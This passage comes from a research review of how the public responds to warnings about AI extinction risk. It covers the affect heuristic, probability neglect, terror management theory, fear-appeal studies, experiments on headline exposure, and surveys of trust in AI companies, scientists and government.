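Dread can also change what people believe about a hazard. According to the theory of the affect heuristic, people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall feeling about it. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this with nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. For each technology they wrote four messages, each describing either its benefits or its risks as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks lower, although the message contained nothing about risks. Likewise, people who read that the risks were low tended to judge the benefits higher.

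This seems to conflict with the 1978 study and its repeat, which found no significant relationship between the perceived risks and benefits of the 30 items. But the researchers had one group rate the risks while ignoring the benefits, and another rate the benefits while ignoring the risks. A feeling that links the two judgements in one person's mind would be hard to detect that way.

People can also make different decisions when the same probability is described more vividly. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When the clinicians read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused to discharge him. When they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one, 41% refused. They probably refused more often in the second case because "20 out of 100"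 made them picture violent people.

The affect heuristic implies that someone may think extinction from AI is less likely simply because they enjoy using a chatbot. A frightening warning about extinction may also lower a person's opinion of AI in medicine, even if the speaker never mentioned medicine.

### When the odds stop mattering

People can have strong feelings about outcomes they think are improbable. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread intensely but consider fairly unlikely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for the more extreme case in which fear hardly changes with the odds.

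Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students to imagine an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to state the most they would pay to avoid it. Students told the chance was 1% would pay a median of $7, and those told it was 99% would pay $10. Other students, who faced a possible loss of $20 instead, would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Raising the chance from 1% to 99% therefore multiplied the amount students would pay to avoid the loss by 18, but increased the amount they would pay to avoid the shock by less than half.

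Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the amount people would pay rises in a straight line as the risk goes from 1% to 99%. At a 5% risk, they would pay $7.12 to avoid the shock, and cutting the risk to 1% would lower that by 12 cents, or less than 2%. The same cut would lower what they would pay to avoid losing $20 from $1.69 to $1, or by about 41%. The probability weighting found in gambles for money implies an even larger drop for the $20 loss, of nearly two thirds. If people react to extinction as the students did to the shock, a government that cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 1% would make the public much safer but do little to calm it.

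The effect is probably somewhat larger in practice. Each student saw only one probability, and 1% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. A person who hears that the risk has fallen from 5% to 1% has both numbers and may find the drop reassuring. Rottenstreich and Hsee also did not test any probability between 1% and 99%, so the straight line may be wrong there, and none of the students was actually about to receive a shock.

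McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, dispute that emotion is why people respond weakly to probability. They found the same weak response when the outcome was an object that evokes little emotion, and argue that it is easier to multiply a probability by a sum of money than by a thing. Their explanation also predicts a weak response to the probability of extinction from AI, because extinction has no obvious price.

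People don't ignore probability altogether, since fewer of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought extinction likely within 10 years than within 50. But they were judging likelihood, and someone can recognise that an outcome is unlikely and still fear it just as much. To test for probability neglect about AI, researchers would have to randomly assign people different odds of catastrophe and measure their fear.

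### Whether people see extinction as a special case

Philosophers who write about existential risk often regard extinction as far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether lay people agree. Using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, they asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and extinction. Only 23% chose the difference between 80% dead and extinction, which meant judging extinction uniquely bad.

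Other participants saw altered versions of the question.

| Version | Share who judged extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Original | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity would otherwise go on to a utopia | 77% |

People seem to have focused on the deaths in the original version. A catastrophe that killed 80% of today's population would kill about 6.4 billion people, and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion, so the first step adds more deaths than the second. In the sterilisation version, where nobody dies, twice as many participants judged extinction uniquely bad. The utopia version shows that most people do care about losing the future when it is described to them and it is a good one.

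People could find large disasters disproportionately terrible and still answer as most of the participants did, so the 23% doesn't mean that people treat mass death as a simple sum. In a model that Slovic and colleagues discuss, the social harm of N deaths in a single accident grows as N^α, and α is greater than 1 if one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. If the harm of extinction is set at 1, the harm of killing 80% of people is 0.8^α. With α = 2, that is 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for the step from 80% to everyone. This last step is larger than the first only when α exceeds about 3.1.

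Slovic and colleagues doubt that any formula based only on deaths can predict how society reacts. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed no one immediately, but it damaged the whole industry because people took it as a sign of worse to come. The attack on Hugging Face could have a similar effect on AI.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people how bad extinction would be, so whether people dread it more than other disasters remains untested. If dread depends on the number of deaths people imagine, an AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity would frighten them nearly as much as one that killed everyone.

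### Reminders of death

Terror management theory predicts that warnings of extinction may drive people's attention away, whereas the research described so far suggests that they should hold it even when the odds are low. Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed the theory in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, and the Seismic Foundation has since used it in its work on AI messages. The theory holds that people who are reminded of death first push the thought away or deny that they are vulnerable. Once the thought has left their conscious attention, they defend the beliefs that give their lives meaning, such as patriotism or religion, and become more hostile to anyone who challenges them. A warning that AI could kill everyone might therefore lead listeners to dismiss the danger and resent the person who raised it.

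The early evidence looked impressive. In 1989, Rosenblatt and colleagues reported an experiment in which 22 American judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted reactions, which corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.75, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect.

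Larger and more careful tests have not found the effect. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in which American students who had thought about death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. With 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories, it found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) found no rise in patriotism in a laboratory study of 101 Norwegians or an online study of 784 Americans.

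Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020) responded to an early version of *Many Labs 4* by arguing that some of the laboratories had recruited too few people, and that the effect appeared when those laboratories were left out. Haaf and colleagues (2020) then reanalysed the data using many different rules for whom to include, and found little support for the effect under any of them. The older literature probably looked so strong mainly because studies were small and positive results were more likely to be published.

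These failures count most against the claim that thoughts of death make people cling to their country or worldview. The replications did not test the more immediate reaction, in which a frightened person decides that the danger is exaggerated or doesn't apply to them. That reaction is plausible, but fear-appeal theory also predicts it when people see nothing they can do about a threat, without assuming a hidden terror of death. The standard experiments are also a poor model of an AI warning. Participants think about their own death, which is inevitable, whereas Amodei and Hubinger describe a catastrophe that they think people can still prevent.

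## What reading a warning does to people's beliefs

People who have just read that AI could end humanity rate AI as slightly more dangerous than people who haven't. The best evidence comes from three headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, each with different participants. They ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans.

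### What five headlines changed

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems, a measure they call perceived capability. The wording has the same weakness as "could" in the Politico poll. The researchers later realised that the answers might also mix up how probable a problem is with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three measures.

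In Study 1, reading the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by an average of 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale, slightly more than in Study 3. That is the same average rise as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not changed.

The table shows how the existential headlines affected each rating. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The p-values here are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

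| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential harm: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential harm: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential harm: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harm: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate harm: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
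| Immediate harm: likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm: likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm: impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm: impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

All the results for existential harm are about whether people believe AI could cause it. Readers may have become more certain that AI could destroy humanity without thinking it much more likely to do so in the next ten years.

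In Study 3, participants in every group rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, but scored the two about the same for impact. This is surprising because the voters Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed considered existential risks much more damaging than economic or ethical ones. The ten-point scale may be one reason for the similar scores, since a person who gives widespread job losses an 8 can give extinction only two points more.

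Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about AI policies and about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports effects only on beliefs. It therefore doesn't show whether the headlines made anyone want stricter rules.

### Whether extinction distracts from other harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from immediate harms. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in 2023, as did Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in a *Scientific American* article that called for a focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also names the computer scientist Timnit Gebru among the critics of the existential risk narrative. The critics reason that attention is limited, so people who worry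 about a future superintelligence will care less about a biased hiring program. Some add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical machines than the products they already sell.

People who read about extinction mostly rated immediate harms the same as the control group did, or slightly higher. If the headlines had distracted them from immediate harms, they should have rated those harms lower. In Study 1, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did, as expected from the affect heuristic, because a bad feeling about AI should make all its risks look worse.

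The experiments make a large distraction effect unlikely but don't rule out a small one. The main evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing significance after adjustment. In the larger Study 3, it rose by 0.11. A simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.16. The unadjusted p-value in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29, so the true effect there could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40.

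Hoes gave a cautious summary in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present problems.

The design also made distraction hard to detect. Participants answered direct questions about bias and misinformation, which would have reminded them of those harms even if the headlines had distracted them. They could also give every risk a 9, whereas newspapers and parliaments have limited room, so a story or bill about one danger takes space from another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, also separates individuals from institutions. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and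 colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, now says he was wrong about both individuals and politics. He thinks the groups campaigning on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other since 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. This is one informed observer's impression, and testing it would require tracking news coverage, budgets and bills over several years, which no survey experiment can do.

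### Longer arguments and willing listeners

People who come to believe that AI could kill everyone have often read a book or had long conversations about it, so having people read five headlines is a weak test of how much a warning can change their beliefs. Studies of longer material report larger changes, but most have weaker designs.

Georgiadis, in *Paper Summary*, describes a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks. The 500 American and Dutch participants were split into ten groups of 50, and each group read one article or watched one video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. But Georgiadis compared the same people before and after, without a control group. Participants who have just watched a video about AI destroying humanity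 can easily guess which way the researcher expects their answer to change, and some will change it for that reason.

Self-reported change is even weaker evidence, because people may misjudge how a text affected them or answer out of politeness. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson asked 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, whether a short text had affected their concern about catastrophic AI risk. 79% said they were more concerned, but the answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned".

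Harvard University hosted a much longer presentation of the case on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

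The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of the 89 attendees gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are ranked, so it can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range.

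The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine raised them and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to show a trend. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the better-informed people didn't change less merely because they were already near the top of the scale.

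Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience was self-selected. People who attend an evening talk called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" are unlikely to be typical, and this audience's median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The attendees may also have been unusually ready to agree with the speaker. About 180 people attended, 129 filled in the first survey, and 40 of those did not fill in the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results overstate the change.

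The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Some people may have changed their answers because they had an hour to think, or because agreeing seemed polite after a talk. Soares also co-wrote this study of his own persuasiveness, and he has an interest in the result. The survey's anonymity helps somewhat, but in a stronger study, independent researchers would assign seats by lottery and also survey the people who didn't get one.

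The pattern among newcomers still seems plausible, and other evidence suggests that well-informed people rarely change their views much. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 22 forecasters and AI experts with opposing views discussed the question for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Many Americans have now heard the argument several times, so if familiarity does reduce the effect, each new warning should change fewer minds than the last.

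None of these studies of lay people shows how long the changes last. Hoes and Gilardi, Georgiadis, and Kestin and Soares all took their final measurements in the same session as the warning. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that holds here, the 6.8-point rise in her study would shrink to about 3.4.

### Acting on the danger or suppressing the fear

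People who believe a warning can respond to it in different ways. The most influential account of how they respond is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). The model explains the effects of fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat to change minds or behaviour.

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, explains that people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or unlikely to affect them, they stop paying attention, even if the remedy is easy. Her example is radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the American authorities said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public did little, partly because people assumed that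 their own homes had less radon than average.

People who feel threatened then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message offers no remedy, they rely on what they already believe about their chances.

People then weigh efficacy against threat. Someone who thinks "I could get skin cancer, but sunscreen will protect me" tries to control the danger and buys sunscreen. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is being manipulative. In Witte's model, the size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or the fear.

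The model predicts that when efficacy is high, more fear always makes a message work better. When efficacy is moderate, it predicts that more fear helps until people think the threat exceeds their ability to deal with it. At that point, which Witte calls the critical point, they switch from action to avoidance. The critical point is hard to locate in advance because people make the comparison in their heads, and a defender of the model can explain almost any failed message afterwards by saying that efficacy was too low.

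Witte classes dreaded and poorly understood hazards, such as radioactive waste and reactor accidents, as high in threat and low in efficacy. Extinction by AI presumably belongs in the same category. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear plants suggests that this was not what most residents wanted to know. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

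Her model fits political dangers less well than personal ones. She lists angry protest by people who live near a reactor, alongside denial, as a way of coping with fear. But ordinary people have no personal precaution like sunscreen against a reactor or an AI system, and protesting, voting or writing to a politician may be their only way to reduce the danger. A researcher who applied her categories mechanically to AI would count some of the most active citizens as people who have given up on reducing the danger.

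### Whether frightening messages backfire

Many practitioners have concluded from the model that frightening people without offering a remedy is counterproductive. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide for health communicators, warns that such messages "can backfire". *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of that claim, combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommended position (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received the more frightening message ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group.

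Messages that told people the remedy worked, or that they could carry it out, had an average effect of 0.43. Messages without such a statement had a smaller but still clearly positive effect of 0.21. These results support the part of Witte's model that says such statements help, but contradict the stronger claim that fear without a remedy usually makes things worse.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed it. The difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They conclude that fear beyond a moderate level neither helps nor hurts, but the interval is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest backfire.

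Several of their other results bear on AI. Messages that recommended a single action, such as a vaccination, worked better than those that recommended a repeated one (average effects of 0.43 and 0.21), so asking people to sign a petition might work better than asking them to join a campaign. Messages that stressed only a threat's severity reliably changed attitudes and intentions but not behaviour, while those that also stressed the listener's own vulnerability changed all three. A warning about "humanity" describes an extremely severe threat but may leave the listener's own vulnerability vague. Some of this research also followed people for longer than the AI studies did. Among messages that mentioned death, the average effect after more than two weeks was 0.35, although that figure comes from only 14 samples.

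Their conclusion that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire applies to the broad categories they tested. Individual results varied far more than chance would explain, and some were strongly negative. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, when Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to encourage vaccination, belief in the false link between vaccines and autism increased. Also, 202 of the 248 samples concerned health, where a remedy usually exists and a doctor can provide it even if the message leaves it out. People who read an AI warning have no equivalent source of help, so 0.21 may be too optimistic for an extinction warning without a remedy.

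Critics of fear appeals also object to counting changes in attitudes and intentions as success. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents, including Gerjo Kok and colleagues, argue that such messages provoke defensive reactions and rarely work. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) combined the few experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. They found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Researchers measure behaviour less often than attitudes or intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

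Climate change research is more relevant to AI, because an individual can do little about either problem. In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole asked small groups of British people to sort pictures by whether they made climate change seem important and whether they made the viewer feel able to act on it. Images of disaster made the issue seem important but tended to make people feel helpless. The pictures that made people feel capable showed ordinary things such as a thermostat.

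In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages meant to evoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by about 12 percentage points. None of the 11 approaches persuaded people to do more of a tedious online task that paid for tree planting. Fear seems to get people to talk about a danger but does little to get them to make an effort. For AI warnings, that distinction is more useful than a general verdict on whether fear appeals work.

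### An extinction warning with and without a remedy

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk is almost purely a threat message, since it proposes no policy. Hubinger's remarks probably also reduce response efficacy, because he admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A listener who believes him learns that the danger is great and that the experts don't know how to remove it. Witte's model predicts that many such listeners will change the subject or decide that he is exaggerating.

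The letter "Pacing the Frontier" proposes a remedy, an international effort to make a slowdown possible. This should raise response efficacy among readers who think governments can cooperate, but do little for those who don't. It does almost nothing for self-efficacy, since the letter addresses the U.S. government and readers can't negotiate with China themselves. To meet both of Witte's conditions, a warning would need to include a policy that people believe could work and something they can personally do to bring it about.

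However, low self-efficacy may matter less for opinions than for action. Telling a pollster you support a law takes little effort or skill, so people who feel powerless can still do it. Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations argued in November 2025, before the warnings of 2026, that existential-risk campaigns "have not produced sustained mobilization". Even if that is right, a majority could still agree with the warnings when asked.

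The closest test of these predictions for AI is Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, which she summarises in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article described only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a third described the dangers first and then the efforts.

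The article that offered no remedy raised perceived existential risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers found this article less credible than the hopeful one, which could be a mild form of the defensive reaction that Witte describes. But on average, any such reaction was too weak to cancel the effect of the fear.

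All three articles raised support for regulation above the control group's level on a question about a federal agency for AI. The hopeful article raised it most, although the differences between the three could be due to chance. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's effect partly to readers' greater belief that regulation would work, or response efficacy. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more, so the remedy seems to have added to the effect of fear rather than replaced it.

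Roniger asks readers to treat the results with caution because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and was unsure which statistical analysis to use. She also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the texts could explain part of what she found. In a later comment on the study, she notes that Republicans perceived higher risks from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. That would make sense if they doubted that a federal agency could do anything about the danger.

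## Whether fear raises or lowers trust in those who govern AI

Someone who fears AI and wants protection from it has to decide who should provide that protection. This may explain why Roniger's Republican participants saw higher risks from AI but were less willing to support regulation. Institutional trust is the expectation that a body, such as a government or company, will act competently and in the public interest. A person can expect one without the other, for example by thinking that a company has brilliant engineers but bad motives.

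Surveys about AI ask about trust in the government, the companies that build AI, AI scientists, and the technology itself. A warning could affect trust in each of these differently. Hubinger's estimate, for instance, might lower a listener's trust in Anthropic but raise their trust in Hubinger.

### Whom Americans trusted in 2026

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% said "not so much", and only 3% said they had a lot. The Straits Times reports that 73% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Someone who trusts the companies' intentions could still share that worry, because the question is about what the companies have done. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*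 (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of large technology companies crosses party lines.

Most of this distrust is probably older than the warnings of 2026. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, lists an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The questions in that poll and later ones are too different to show whether trust has risen or fallen since. Gallup (2026) allows a better comparison over time, although it asks about businesses in general. The share of Americans who trust them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, after rising gradually for two years. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%.

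Trust in politicians is little higher. About half of the respondents in the October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* trusted neither party on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. These questions measure trust in politicians, and people may have more trust in the officials who would inspect AI systems. Quinnipiac University (2026) concluded from a March poll that trust in AI itself "remains low".

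The best evidence on AI scientists is slightly older. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,555 American adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025, all from a panel recruited by random sampling. Participants rated AI scientists and scientists in general from 1 to 5 on 13 items. The table gives some of the 2025 averages, where higher scores are more favourable.

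| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

People doubt AI scientists' values and foresight more than their ability. But AI scientists' score of 2.97 for trustworthiness is almost exactly the midpoint, so the average American is neutral about them. Views of AI scientists are also less partisan than views of scientists in general. On the average of all 13 items in 2025, liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher, down from 0.48 a year earlier. Overall opinion of AI scientists did not change significantly between the two years, although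 many more people were using AI. The warnings of 2026 may have made AI scientists look more honest or more reckless, but Walter and colleagues have not published figures from after those warnings.

### Protection or blame

Frightened people may put more trust in whoever seems able to protect them. The best-known example is the "rally round the flag" effect after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when Gallup's approval rating for President George W. Bush rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks. *Anxious Politics* (2015), by the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian, describes experiments in which people made anxious about a disease outbreak put more trust in health experts.

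Fear can also make people blame the authorities for letting the danger arise. During an epidemic of "mad cow disease", British ministers assured the public for years that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably spread to people, in whom it was fatal. Many people then trusted the government less on food safety because of its earlier assurances.

AI looks more like the British case. In 2001 the attack came from abroad, and the president named an enemy and promised to act. But American companies are building the systems that Coxon and Hubinger fear, and Trump has called the warnings a hoax, so people who believe the warnings have little reason to rally behind him.

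Both hypotheses can be right, each about different institutions. A warning could lower trust in OpenAI while raising trust in the scientists who issued it. People may also want a government they don't trust to protect them if no one else can. A poll showing that frightened people want the government to act therefore doesn't show that fear has made them trust it.

### How distrust can make a danger look larger

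Trust may also affect fear. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested this in *Perception of Hazards* (2000) by asking students to rate 25 technologies and activities. When students knew little about a hazard, those with more trust in the responsible authorities saw smaller risks and larger benefits. For familiar hazards, trust had no significant relationship with perceived risk or benefit. They concluded that people who can't judge a danger themselves rely on their opinion of those in charge of it.

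This should apply strongly to advanced AI, since hardly anyone outside the AI companies can check whether those companies control their most capable models. Someone who already thinks OpenAI puts profit before safety will probably find an extinction warning more plausible than someone who admires the company would. In that case, the distrust came first and helped produce the fear.

Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust in an institution may be hard to restore once lost. He gave students 45 invented news stories about a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. Slovic attributed this partly to the fact that an accident is a definite event that makes headlines, while a safe year offers no such event to report. Similarly, the July attack on Hugging Face received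 wide coverage, but newspapers don't report that millions of AI agents follow instructions on an ordinary day. He also argued that people tend to find bad news more credible, and that those who distrust an institution may avoid the contact with it that could change their minds.

The choice of stories may account for some of Slovic's result, because a nuclear accident is a bigger event than a good inspection report. People's existing views matter too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people who trust an industry judge new information about it more favourably, so an accident may reduce their trust less than Slovic's principle suggests. Gallup's figures fit the principle only loosely. Trust grew gradually for two years and then fell, but in 2026 it was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

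### Fear and trust in the same people

Bullock and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on how fear of AI relates to trust. They analysed an online survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted with commercial panels between May and July 2023. The sample was matched to the census on age, sex, education, income, race and region.

They measured perceived risk by averaging answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, to statements that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. Trust in the technology was the average trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. Trust in companies combined a general question with two others, on whether developers put safety before profit and whether they can control their systems. Trust in government combined a question on how far people trust governments as part of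 the AI system with two on whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules.

People thought governments were able to regulate AI but did not trust them. Average trust in governments was 3.09 out of 7, lower than the 3.42 for companies. The average rating of governments' power to enforce rules effectively was 4.79.

People who saw more risk tended to have less trust in the technology (a correlation of −0.43), in companies (−0.39) and, on the general question, in governments (−0.31). The simple version of the protection hypothesis predicts a positive correlation with trust in government. When all three government questions were combined, the correlation was still negative, but only −0.12. The published averages and spreads imply that the two questions about power, taken together, had almost no relationship with perceived risk, so people who saw more risk were less likely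 to trust the government but about as likely as others to think it could act.

Bullock and colleagues then tested how trust and perceived risk predict support for two policies: (1) slowing AI development, through public campaigns or regulation, and (2) banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations support rises when a predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other predictors stay the same. All the models adjust for age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI.

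| Predictor | Slowing: trust only | Slowing: risk added | Ban: trust only | Ban: risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support for both policies. A person who scores 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scores about 0.8 points higher on the seven-point scale of support for slowing AI. People who trust companies or the technology more tend to want fewer restrictions, while people who trust government more tend to want more restrictions.

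The result for government needs care, because it appears only after adjusting for the other kinds of trust. On its own, the combined measure of trust in government had a correlation of just −0.05 with support for slowing AI. People who trust government also tend to trust companies, and trust in companies goes with less support, so the two tendencies cancel out. For two predictors, the adjusted coefficient is

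β = (r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of trust in government and trust in companies with support, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. With the survey's figures, this is (−0.05 + 0.50 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.21, close to the 0.23 in the table. The positive coefficient describes people who trust government more than their opinion of companies would lead one to expect.

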